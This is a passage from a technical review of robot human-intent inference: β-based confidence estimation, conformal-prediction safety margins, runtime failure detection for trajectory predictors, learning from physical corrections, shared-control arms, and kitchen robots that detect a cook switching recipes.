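| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Branches at calculated time | Correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Branches at calculated time | Even | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| Branches at calculated time | Wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |

Waiting for the calculated time kept the average gap above half a metre even when the robot car started with the wrong belief, and the car still got further than when it guarded against both cases throughout. But the standard deviation of the gap (0.77 m or more) was larger than the average, so some runs may have ended in contact. The 0.33-second planner is a weak comparison, because the researchers included it to show how an uninformed choice can go wrong.

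They also calculated how soon a robot that estimates β could detect that its model is wrong. In a simulated bookshop, the robot assumed that a person walking at 0.6 m/s was heading for the door. Starting from even odds, it needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, to reach 90% confidence that the model did not fit her, depending on where she started. These are best-case times, which assume she moves in the way that reveals the mismatch soonest.

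In the open space near the door, she could walk directly away from it, which showed the robot that she wasn't going there. In a cramped corner, the few steps open to her could lead towards the door or somewhere else, so the robot learned little from them. Detection also took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should replan at intervals shorter than this best-case detection time and be more cautious in confined spaces.

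The starting estimate matters for other ways of learning too. In the same bookshop, a robot used small corrections to estimate how much a person cared about reaching her goal compared with avoiding obstacles. If it began by assuming she mostly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that she mostly wanted to reach the goal. Shelves blocked her direct path, so at first she had to walk around them whatever she preferred. A better starting value would have let the robot learn any of the other settings in less than 2.2 seconds.

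The 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues had already found a wide range of times for a simpler question. Its robot started out 90% sure that a person was walking at random. It took 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she was walking straight if she kept exactly to her line, and 11.2 seconds if she kept veering by about 15 degrees. All these calculations require the correct answer to be among the robot's hypotheses, so they don't apply to a person whose goal the robot hasn't considered.

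### Sizing a safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sizes a safety margin from past errors, so the robot doesn't need to know why its predictor goes wrong.

Suppose a robot has recordings of 99 people walking. For each person, it predicts where they will be in two seconds and measures the error. It then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 95th is 0.8 m. If it draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around its prediction for a new person, the circle will contain her with at least 95% probability.

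This works because her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, provided that she is no different from the people in the recordings. There is therefore a 95% chance that her error is among the 95 smallest. For k recorded errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the rule is

margin C = the p-th smallest error, where p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and the guarantee is

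P(new error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

The rule needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, extended this to whole paths. To be 95% sure that a person stays within the margins at all of 20 moments, their method allows a failure rate of only 0.25% at each moment. With 2,000 recordings, the margin at each moment is the fifth-largest error recorded for that moment. With fewer than 399 recordings, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors, so the robot has no margin it can guarantee.

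Spreading the failure rate over so many moments makes the margins cautious. In a test with three simulated pedestrians, 498 of 500 new recordings (99.6%) stayed within the margins throughout, compared with the guaranteed 95%. In a driving simulator, a car using the method at an intersection with four pedestrians broke its safety limit in one of 100 runs.

However, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the driving test. To keep the car moving, the researchers used the smallest margin they had found for each forecast length and let the planner breach a margin when it had no other solution.

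The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet among real people. New behaviour must come from the same distribution as the recordings used to set the margins, and the robot's movements must not change that behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may change a pedestrian's behaviour by coming too close. They suggest a more robust version of the method that allows for limited changes in the distribution but requires larger margins.

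Even when both assumptions hold, the 95% figure is an average over everyone the robot meets. If one in 1,000 recorded drivers runs a stop sign, the robot could be wrong about all of those drivers and still be right about more than 95% of drivers overall. Conformal prediction therefore might not have helped the car at the stop sign, even with suitable calibration data.

### Margins that adjust as the robot moves

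Adaptive versions change the margin in response to recent errors. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the failure rate used to calculate the margin after each observation:

δ(next) = δ(now) + γ · (δ(target) − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the margin adapts. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.05, each prediction within the margin raises the working rate by 0.25 percentage points, which eventually shrinks the margin. Each miss lowers the rate by 4.75 points, cancelling 19 successes. If the rate starts at 5%, a second miss in a row pushes it below zero, and the robot then uses the largest physically possible error as the margin.

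This version doesn't assume that new behaviour resembles old recordings, but its guarantee is weaker. The share of predictions within the margin approaches the target only over a long period. In the example, the guaranteed average is 93% after 100 steps and gets closer to 95% as the robot continues. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular moment, so the misses could all happen together when a driver does something unusual.

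It also covers only predictions one step ahead. The robot has to wait three seconds to measure the error in a three-second forecast, and by then a car at 21 m/s has travelled 63 m. For longer forecasts, Dixit and colleagues use the delayed errors as a practical approximation.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws at each target failure rate. With a target of 2.5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs where the planner found a path, and it passed closer to the frisbee than it did with two other methods of estimating uncertainty. But the planner found a path in only 83.8% of runs, compared with 87.4% and 97.1% for the other methods. The researchers attribute this to sudden jumps in the size of the margin. A drone flying near a person would need a safe fallback for when the planner finds no path.

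*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more conformal planners and argues that the approach can be a basis for "provably safe" planning, although any such proof holds only under its assumptions. *CoCoNav* (2026) argues that those assumptions are hard to satisfy in crowds, because prediction errors change as the people around the robot rearrange themselves.

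Some recent gains come from changing the shape of the margin. If a predictor judges a walker's heading well but her speed badly, its errors fall mostly along her path, and a circle large enough to contain them wastes space on both sides of her. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* reports that adaptive ellipses contained people's actual positions more often than adaptive circles, by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points, while covering 60% less area. Smaller regions should make a robot less likely to freeze in a crowd. But it is still unclear how well the ellipses would deal with one person who does something rare, because the coverage figures are averages.

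### Noticing that a predictor has failed

A runtime detector raises an alarm, rather than adjusting a margin, when the situation seems unlike the predictor's training data. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a snow-covered intersection, where roads are slippery, visibility is poor and drivers behave differently. Each forecast may be only slightly off, but the errors can add up as the cars respond to each other. Detectors that examine one frame at a time work well for classifying images, but they can miss this buildup of errors.

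The paper therefore uses quickest change detection, a statistical method that accumulates evidence over time. Suppose conditions change and a predictor's errors rise by one standard deviation on average. An alarm triggered by a single error at least three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 frames to go off. A simple change detector keeps a running total instead. For each frame, it adds the amount by which the error exceeds normal, minus half a standard deviation, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. With an alarm level of five standard deviations, it would go off after about 10 frames. Both would raise a false alarm roughly once in 700 to 900 frames.

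These figures assume that successive errors are independent and normally distributed, which is unrealistic on the road. According to the paper, a predictor's errors depend on the driving situation, which can change without any visible sign. A detector that expects one steady pattern of error may therefore mistake an ordinary change for a failure. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a detector that allows for several patterns of error.

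Many older change detectors also need to know in advance what the errors will look like after the change, which designers rarely know. According to the 2026 paper, its detector doesn't need this information and performs as well as methods that do. This would help with a driver who runs a stop sign, whose behaviour nobody has modelled, but the detector would have very little time. At ten frames a second, even the 10-frame delay in the simple case lasts one second, in which Nakamura and Bansal's car travels 21 m. False alarms would come every minute or two, and reducing them would mean a longer delay.

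## A person who corrects a robot arm for a reason it cannot represent

In the cases so far, a robot predicted where people would go to stay out of their way. A household robot may also have to learn how someone wants a job done. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a kitchen table, and a woman pushes the arm down because she wants cups carried close to the tabletop. The robot can avoid hitting the table, but its hypothesis space has no feature for distance to the table, so it cannot represent the objective she has in mind.

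*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied people pushing a seven-joint arm for reasons the robot cannot represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to people who guide the arm through a whole task. Both studies apply the noisily rational model to how a person moves the robot instead of how she walks.

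### How a push teaches the wrong lesson

The robot describes each path by a few features, such as how close the cup comes to a laptop or how fast the arm moves. Its objective is to keep a weighted sum of them low:

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ is a feature's total along the path, and each weight θ sets how much that feature matters. The designer chooses the features, and the robot learns the weights.

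When someone pushes the arm, a standard learner estimates the path she wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. The bend is smooth, so nearby points on the path move too. The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights to make the bent path cheaper:

new θ = θ − α · (Φ of bent path − Φ of planned path)

Here α sets the size of the change. Finally, the robot plans a new path with the new weights.

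These numbers are illustrative and describe a single point on the path. The robot has a feature for closeness to the laptop, with a weight of 1, so it tries to keep the cup away. The cup is 30 cm higher than the laptop and 40 cm to one side, which puts it 50 cm away. The woman pushes the cup down 20 cm, which leaves it about 41 cm from the laptop.

The robot has no feature for the change she wanted, but it does have one for the cup's distance from the laptop, which her push reduced by 9 cm. It therefore infers that she minds the cup being near the laptop less than it had assumed. With α at 0.05 per centimetre, the weight on this feature drops from 1 to 0.56. The new plan may pass closer to the laptop without being any lower, so she has to push again. After two more pushes of the same size, the weight is −0.32 and the robot steers the cup towards the laptop.

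In the 2018 study's example, the robot has no feature for its distance from the person. When she pushes the arm away from her body, she also happens to lower it, so the robot learns to carry things closer to the table.

Keeping a belief over many possible weights doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that a belief over listed goals couldn't reveal an unlisted one.

### A belief over objectives and β

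Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β, as Fisac and colleagues did for pedestrians. They call β situational confidence, meaning the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person is doing. The robot keeps a joint belief over feature weights and β, whereas the quadcopter's was over goals and β.

The probability of the person's input, either a push or a full demonstration, is proportional to exp(−β · cost). Doubling every weight and halving β would give identical predictions, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make β comparable across objectives.

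If one set of weights explains the input well, the probability concentrates on those weights at a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can flag a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every objective.

The robot's next step should depend on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what she means, while one that works alone with occasional corrections could ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push needs no separate rule, because at β = 0 every push is equally likely under every objective, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change.

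### A shortcut for single pushes

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, because the weights can take any value in a continuous range. The researchers therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was, without first working out the weights.

They assume that the person first decides which features to change, then changes them with as little effort as possible. For each push, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. The estimate is

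β = k / (2λ · (effort of actual push − effort of smallest push))

Effort is the square of the push's strength, k is the number of directions in which a push can vary, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. A push that wastes little effort gives a high β.

In the laptop example, the woman moved the cup 20 cm, which brought it 8.8 cm closer to the laptop. Moving it straight towards the laptop would have taken only 8.8 cm. If strength is proportional to distance in units of 10 cm, with k = 3 and λ = 1, then β is about 0.46. Someone trying to bring the cup closer to the laptop might have aimed 20 degrees off the direct line and moved it 9.5 cm for the same result, which would give a β of about 11.

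To turn β into a probability that the features explain a push, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew. They used these to work out which values of β were typical of explained and unexplained pushes. The robot then scales its learning:

new θ = θ − α · w · (Φ of bent path − Φ of planned path)

The factor w is close to 1 when the features probably explain the push and close to 0 when they probably don't. It also depends on how the push changed the features. If w is 0.1 for the woman's first push, the laptop weight drops from 1 to 0.96 instead of 0.56.

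In the recordings, β was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (p = 0.0017). Its values clustered near zero for unexplained pushes but ranged widely for explained ones, because some people pushed more precisely than others. A clumsy push about a feature the robot knows can therefore look unexplained, and the robot will learn less from it than it should. The unexplained pushes also changed the robot's known features noticeably, so a standard learner would have learned something from them.

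### Guiding a cup of coffee past a laptop

After a full demonstration, the robot has time to compute the joint belief. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and estimated probabilities by comparing each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated paths.

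When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each led the robot to the right weights with high confidence when used alone. The other two came too close to the laptop. Using all 12 together, the robot still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations.

People then tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. As the researchers wanted, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at low β, and combining the demonstrations lowered β further.

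But when people demonstrated the same preference from a different starting position, some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were protecting it. Other people took a short path near the laptop, and for them β stayed low. The same unlisted preference could therefore seem well explained or not, depending on the route a person took.

In the last test, the robot's hypothesis space included the right feature, distance to the table, but the feature's mathematical definition didn't match how people thought of it. The definition added up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed natural to them. A single demonstration left the robot unsure which of several objectives the person had in mind, although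 all 12 together pointed to the right one.

### Twelve people push the arm

Both papers report one user study of learning from pushes, in which 12 new participants corrected a physical JACO arm as it carried a cup. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both a standard learner and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

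The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the arm's actual path and those of the ideal one. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is greater when the weights swing back and forth. Participants rated the robot on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
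| Distance travelled by weights | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). But their ratings of whether it had done the task as they wanted, or understood what they wanted, didn't differ significantly between the methods. That is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to lower the cup avoids learning something false about the laptop but still holds the cup too high.

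The study was small, and its conditions favoured the method. The researchers showed participants the desired path before each task and kept the objects in the same places. They had also calibrated the estimate of β on pushes about the same kinds of features. They acknowledge that without such calibration, two settings chosen by hand can strongly affect how well the method works, and that they had no automatic way to choose these settings.

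### When a wrong objective fits

Bobu and colleagues think the method's biggest limitation is perhaps that a wrong objective can explain a correction by accident. With three features, people who pushed the arm away from their own bodies sometimes looked as though they were pushing it away from the laptop. With 100 features, or a neural network in place of a list of features, some objective will explain almost any single push. The robot would then be highly confident in a wrong answer. Only many varied examples can expose the mistake, because a wrong objective that fits one push is unlikely to fit them all.

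A low β may mean that the robot lacks a feature, or that the noisily rational model poorly describes how the person chooses. For example, someone who pushes the arm sideways because a chair is in her way may care about exactly what the robot thinks she cares about. The researchers say they cannot tell these two problems apart with their approach.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives an earlier test for missing features, designed for a robot that takes orders. The robot fits its weights to the orders it has received, then decides whether following the latest one would serve the person best. After a single order, the best-fitting weights will normally make that order sensible, and the paper proves that a robot with no missing features will nearly always obey it. A robot that would refuse even its first order is therefore probably missing a feature, and it should become more obedient.

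The study also found that a robot obeys too little when its model is missing features and too much when its model includes irrelevant ones. It therefore recommends that designers use a more complex model if they want the robot to err towards obedience. In its analysis, a robot with extra features still served people better than one that obeyed every order.

Extra features make a robot more likely to go along with a person, but they also give it more ways to explain a push wrongly by accident. A designer who adds features to make the robot more compliant will therefore need more evidence before trusting a high β.

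### Handing back control

A robot that detects that it doesn't understand what someone is doing can stop interfering. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm by remote control while the robot guesses her goal and helps her reach it. The arm's movement blends her command with the robot's, so if she wants something outside the goals the robot considers, the help works against her.

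Their robot estimates β for each known goal from how much extra cost her movements have added per time step, compared with the best route to that goal. It then sets her share of control using the most likely goal:

person's share = 1/β, or 100% if β is below 1

When β for that goal is 4, she supplies a quarter of the movement and the robot supplies three quarters. When it is 1 or less, she has full control.

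In one demonstration, the researchers moved a simulated arm along the ideal path to a goal that wasn't one of the two on the robot's list. The robot's probability for one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 100%. A robot that shared control according to that probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong place. But the β for each listed goal stayed low enough to leave the user in charge.

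Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer the simulated arm in three tasks: reaching a goal on the robot's list, reaching a goal not on the list, and pouring from a cup, which was also not on the list. They did each task without help, with the confidence-based method, and with an established method that gives the robot more control as the arm nears its predicted goal.

For the listed goal, the confidence-based method reduced effort, measured in key presses, and did about as well as the established method. For the unknown tasks, it required fewer key presses than the established method (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). But it performed about the same as no help, because it effectively gave none.

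The established method looked more efficient for pouring on one measure, based on squared speeds, but the researchers noticed that this method was forcing people smoothly to the wrong goal and preventing them from pouring.

The robot had to learn the new task before it could give real help. Each person demonstrated each unknown task five times, and the robot fitted a new cost function to the demonstrations and added it to its list. With the new goal listed, people pressed fewer keys than without help but were no more accurate. The gain for pouring was larger, in both effort and efficiency.

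Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady user heading for a known goal might seem to the robot to want something new. The robot would then withdraw its help from someone who needs it. Their participants were mostly young people with a technical background, so the study gives little indication of how often this would happen to people who depend on an assistive arm.

### Teaching the missing feature

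Demonstrating a whole task is an indirect way to teach one missing feature. When the woman guides the cup to the table, her path reflects everything she cares about, and the robot has to separate the height of the cup from the rest. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot ask instead for a feature trace, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from the table, the woman would start with the arm high and lower it towards the tabletop.

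The robot asks for traces when a push gives a β below a threshold. It then trains a small neural network to score arm positions so that each position on a trace scores higher than every later one. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the study, supplies 741 comparisons. Ten such traces supply 7,410, plus 90 comparisons that make all the starting points score alike and all the end points score alike. The training allows for small mistakes by treating each comparison as noisily rational.

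The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then updates that weight using the earlier push it couldn't explain, and plans a new path.

The researchers compared feature traces with a neural network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations. An expert taught both on a real arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing: distance to the table, to a laptop or to a person. The objectives learned with feature traces were closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. The resulting paths also scored better on the true objective across 100 pairs of start and end points.

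Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the same three features in simulation, using ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.0964). The researchers had expected some loss of quality, and they don't claim the two sets of features are equally good. Objectives built on the participants' features were still more accurate than those the comparison network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

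However, the researchers told the participants which feature to teach. The woman with the cup would have to recognise for herself that the height bothered her and then think of movements that showed it. The researchers expect this to be hard for abstract features such as comfort, and say that all-or-nothing constraints may be awkward to teach with gradual traces. The networks also picked up accidental patterns in the data when learning from positions and orientations together, so the researchers trained each network on only one of the two.

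*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching before the robot starts work. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates how to combine them. The robot then doesn't need to detect a missing feature through a failed correction, but only if the person can think of everything that matters in advance.

### When people decide to step in

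All these methods learn from how someone moves the robot, but ignore how long they watched before intervening. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, examined whether the timing of a correction is also informative. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a seven-joint arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it at any time. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections.

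The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion. One was the usual noisily rational measure, which here tracked how much the robot's movement lengthened its path to the goal. The others included how directly the arm headed for the goal and how steadily it moved. A baseline network used only the noisily rational measure.

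The network with seven features predicted interventions more accurately over 200 random splits of the data. Removing the noisily rational measure made it worse in most comparisons, so that measure is informative but incomplete. People seem to respond to how the robot moves as well as to the cost of its path. A robot that attributes every intervention to cost alone could therefore mistake a complaint about jerky motion for a preference about the route.

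The study tested whether timing helps to identify the hole a person has in mind as soon as she takes hold of the arm, but not whether timing can reveal a missing feature. Combining the timing with where she gripped the arm and which way she first moved it gave better estimates than either source alone when the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. With those included, location alone did better. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole.

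## A cook who changes recipes halfway

A kitchen robot can misjudge a cook who starts making a berry smoothie but ends up making a fruit parfait, even if both recipes are in its goal set. The robot assumes that she wants the same thing from start to finish, so it counts everything she did for the smoothie as evidence against the parfait.

Suppose the robot considers only these two recipes and finds them equally likely at first. Suppose also that an action specific to one recipe is four times as likely when the cook is making that recipe as when she is making the other. After five smoothie actions, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for the smoothie. If she then switches, her first parfait action only lowers them to 256 to 1. The odds are even after five parfait actions, and the robot favours the parfait only after the sixth.

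The delay is longer if some of her actions serve both recipes. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs may be planning a frittata or a soufflé. Shared actions leave the odds unchanged, so if every other action after the switch is shared, the robot needs about twelve actions to catch up. It also can't discard everything it saw before the switch, because the berries she fetched for the smoothie can go into the parfait.

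### A filter that allows for a change of mind

The older remedy is to assume a small, fixed chance at every step that the person has changed her goal. Baker and colleagues tested this as an account of how people interpret movement. In some of their animations, a figure walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, which suggested it was heading for goal A. It then turned towards goal B. Viewers quickly changed their answer to B, while a model with one fixed goal still gave A the higher probability. A model that used only the latest step switched to B after the turn, but it left out the earlier clue that the figure had passed up the gap.

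The model with occasional switches matched people's judgments best, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.82 for the fixed-goal model. The difference was larger when people saw the whole path and then judged which goal the figure had at an earlier point (0.95 compared with 0.57).

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used the same idea for a robot arm that helps someone steering it with a joystick. The robot updates its belief about her goal with

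new b(g) ∝ P(u | x; g) · Σ P(g | g′) · b(g′)

The sum runs over every goal g′ she may have had one step earlier. Δ is the chance that she switches goals at each step, which Jain and Argall set to 0.1. P(g | g′) is 1 − Δ if the goal stays the same and Δ/(n − 1) for each of the other n − 1 goals. Before each update, the robot moves a little probability from every goal to the others, much as the quadcopter gradually discounted old evidence about β. This keeps any goal's probability from falling so low that new evidence would take a long time to raise it again.

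The table applies this filter to the two recipes. In every row, the cook first takes five smoothie actions. The next two columns show what happens if she then starts on the parfait, and the last shows what happens if she takes three shared actions instead.

| Δ | Smoothie after five smoothie actions | Parfait after one parfait action | Parfait actions until the robot favours it | Smoothie after three shared actions |
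|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 6 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 3 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 37% | 2 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 68% | 1 | 52% |

With a higher Δ, the robot detects the switch sooner but also raises more false alarms. If the single parfait action was a slip, the robot with Δ at 0.3 has wrongly stopped expecting a smoothie, while the one with Δ at 0.01 has barely changed its estimate. A high Δ also makes the robot lose confidence while the cook does things that fit both recipes, even though nothing suggests that she has changed her mind.

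The best value of Δ depends on how often people switch recipes. If Δ were 0.1 per step, the robot would expect a cook to change recipes about three times during a 29-step recipe. A long list of recipes also slows the detection of a switch, because the filter divides Δ among the alternatives. With 30 recipes and Δ at 0.1, each alternative receives about 0.3% of the current favourite's probability at each step.

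Jain and Argall tested their filter with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. In each of four tasks, the participants steered the arm to every goal in turn, then did one extra trial in which they changed goals partway. Jain and Argall compared the filter with a method that weighs the whole path so far and assumes a single goal. That method was right more of the time when people kept to one goal, and the filter was right more of the time when they switched, but neither difference was significant.

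The two methods differed more clearly in how confident they were when wrong. After a switch, the fixed-goal method often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and the filter did significantly better on a score that penalises confident errors (p < 0.01). Such errors matter because this robot takes more control as the gap in probability between its two most probable goals widens, so it would push hardest against the user when it was confidently wrong. It gives no help while the gap is below 30 percentage points, and takes 70% of the control once the gap passes 90.

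The same participants also watched recorded movements of the arm and named the object it was heading for. They too were right less often when the goal changed partway, so some of the difficulty comes from the movements themselves.

### Working out which past actions still count

The filter discounts all old evidence at the same rate, whether or not it is relevant to the new goal. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) instead have the robot work out which of the cook's earlier actions still matter.

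A person and a robot take turns doing the steps of a recipe in a kitchen. Either can do any step, but neither can repeat an action. The robot has a complete list of the recipes the person might make, and a policy bank that stores many, but not all, of the ways to make each one.

The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions belong to what she is making now. When she does something new, the robot adds it to every subset. It then checks each subset to see whether any known way of making a single recipe includes all of its actions, allowing for changes in their order. The robot assumes that she hasn't switched recipes unless every subset fails this check, in which case it infers that she has.

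The robot then has to find new subsets of her past actions. Fourteen actions have 16,384 possible subsets, so the robot ranks the actions by how common they are across recipes and discards the least common first. When the remaining actions could all belong to one recipe, it adds her latest action and keeps the result as a candidate. It tracks up to three candidates because it may still be unclear which recipe she has switched to.

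In a trial on a physical robot, a person started making a berry smoothie. Once the berries were out and the blender was on, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. The person then put the yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. Under the method's rules, this is a sign that the person has switched recipes if no known recipe combines all three actions. The robot can then disregard the blender, which few dishes need, and keep the berries, which also suit a parfait. In the trial, it quickly detected the switch to a fruit parfait, then fetched oatmeal and added fruit.

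The researchers repeated the task with Jain and Argall's filter, using the same opening actions and switch. The filter recognised the smoothie but had trouble with the parfait until the final step. One of the researchers acted as the cook in a single demonstration, and a guess counted as correct if the right recipe was among the robot's top three.

### Helping in a way that reveals the goal

The robot also uses its own turns to find out what the person wants. It counts how many plausible recipes each available action would serve and prefers actions that serve many.

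Suppose a smoothie, a parfait and a bowl of oatmeal are all still possible. Berries suit all three, yogurt suits two, and only the smoothie needs the blender. The robot fetches the berries first and then the yogurt. Because neither partner can repeat an action, the cook is left with steps that suit fewer dishes, so the robot can learn more about her goal from her next move, such as switching on the blender, which would fit only the smoothie.

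To choose an action, the robot looks three actions ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each point. It adds up the counts for its own turns only, because including hers would lead it to favour plans in which she did the shared steps and revealed little. Each choice takes two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card.

This depends on the rules of the kitchen. A real cook can wait to see what the robot does, or fetch a second bowl, and neither would help the robot narrow down the recipe. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for waiting or repeated actions.

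### 870 changes of recipe

The main test was a simulation with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Each recipe could be the first goal and any of the other 29 the second, which gave 870 ordered pairs. The researchers ran each pair three times with three kinds of simulated cook. One kept the same goal throughout. Another switched once, at a random point, and otherwise acted perfectly. The third also switched once but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step.

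They compared their method with Jain and Argall's filter and with two methods that choose revealing actions but assume a fixed goal. The results on the four measures were:

| Measure | Cook keeps one goal | Cook switches |
|---|---|---|
| First correct guess after the switch | Does not apply | Sooner than the other methods |
| Last wrong guess | About halfway through, similar to the filter and earlier than the other two | Earlier than all the other methods |
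| Share of guesses that were correct | No advantage claimed | Higher than the other methods |
| Extra steps needed to finish | Few | Few, even when the cook made mistakes |

A correct recipe took 28.7 steps on average. The last wrong guess is a more reliable measure of recognition than the first correct guess, because a robot can guess the right recipe early by luck and then switch to a wrong one.

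The simulation doesn't show which part of the method produced the gains. Unlike the filter, the new method selects which past actions to keep and chooses actions that reveal the goal. The researchers don't report a version with only one of these features. A version that tracked subsets but chose its actions as the filter does would have shown how much the tracking contributes.

The test for a switch is all or nothing, so one mistaken action can make every subset fail and lead the robot to infer a switch that never happened. The same can happen when a cook makes a familiar dish in a way missing from the policy bank. There were few extra steps with the error-prone cook, which suggests that the robot usually recovers from false alarms, at least when mistakes are random. A cook who consistently did something unusual might be harder to follow.

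The method also needs a complete list of possible goals. If someone abandons the smoothie for a dish that isn't on the list, the robot may find no subset that fits, or one that fits the wrong recipe. Tracking subsets doesn't solve this problem, which also arises when a walker's destination isn't listed.

### Letting a language model propose the recipe

A second study by the same group, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed list. Its method is called BALI, short for Bidirectional Action–Language Inference. The cook first says roughly what she wants, such as something sweet and healthy. A language model then suggests dishes that fit both her words and her actions so far, and scores how well each one fits. After each action, it removes dishes that no longer make sense and adds new ones.

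A cook who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast could want many dishes, but once she fetches oats and fruit, she is probably making fruit oatmeal or a parfait. The robot plans a few steps ahead and chooses actions that suit both the likely dishes and her stated preferences.

BALI can also ask her a question. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, which is zero when one dish has all the probability and highest when all n dishes are equally likely:

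H = −Σ p(g) · log p(g)

It asks a question when

H > C · log n

where C is the cost of interrupting her. C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't keep pestering her. Because log n is the largest value that H can reach with n dishes, the rule amounts to asking when uncertainty, as a share of its maximum, exceeds C.

Suppose C falls from 1 to 0.5 over five steps, and there are four possible dishes. If one dish has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, uncertainty is 68% of its maximum, and the robot asks four steps after its last question. If the leading dish has a probability of 90%, uncertainty is only 31%, so the robot keeps cooking without asking.

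The robot chooses a question by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty on average. If it can't tell whether the cook is making oatmeal or a parfait, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled would resolve the uncertainty, but asking about fruit would not. The formula for when to ask doesn't use this estimate, so the robot could interrupt because it is very uncertain, even when none of its questions would help much.

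### How well BALI worked

The researchers simulated 967 cooking sessions with 30 recipes. In each one, the robot received two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", that fitted the cook's chosen dish. They compared BALI with three other methods. One had a language model simply pick the robot's next action, another ignored what the cook said, and the third, an earlier method called GOOD, infers goals from dialogue alone.

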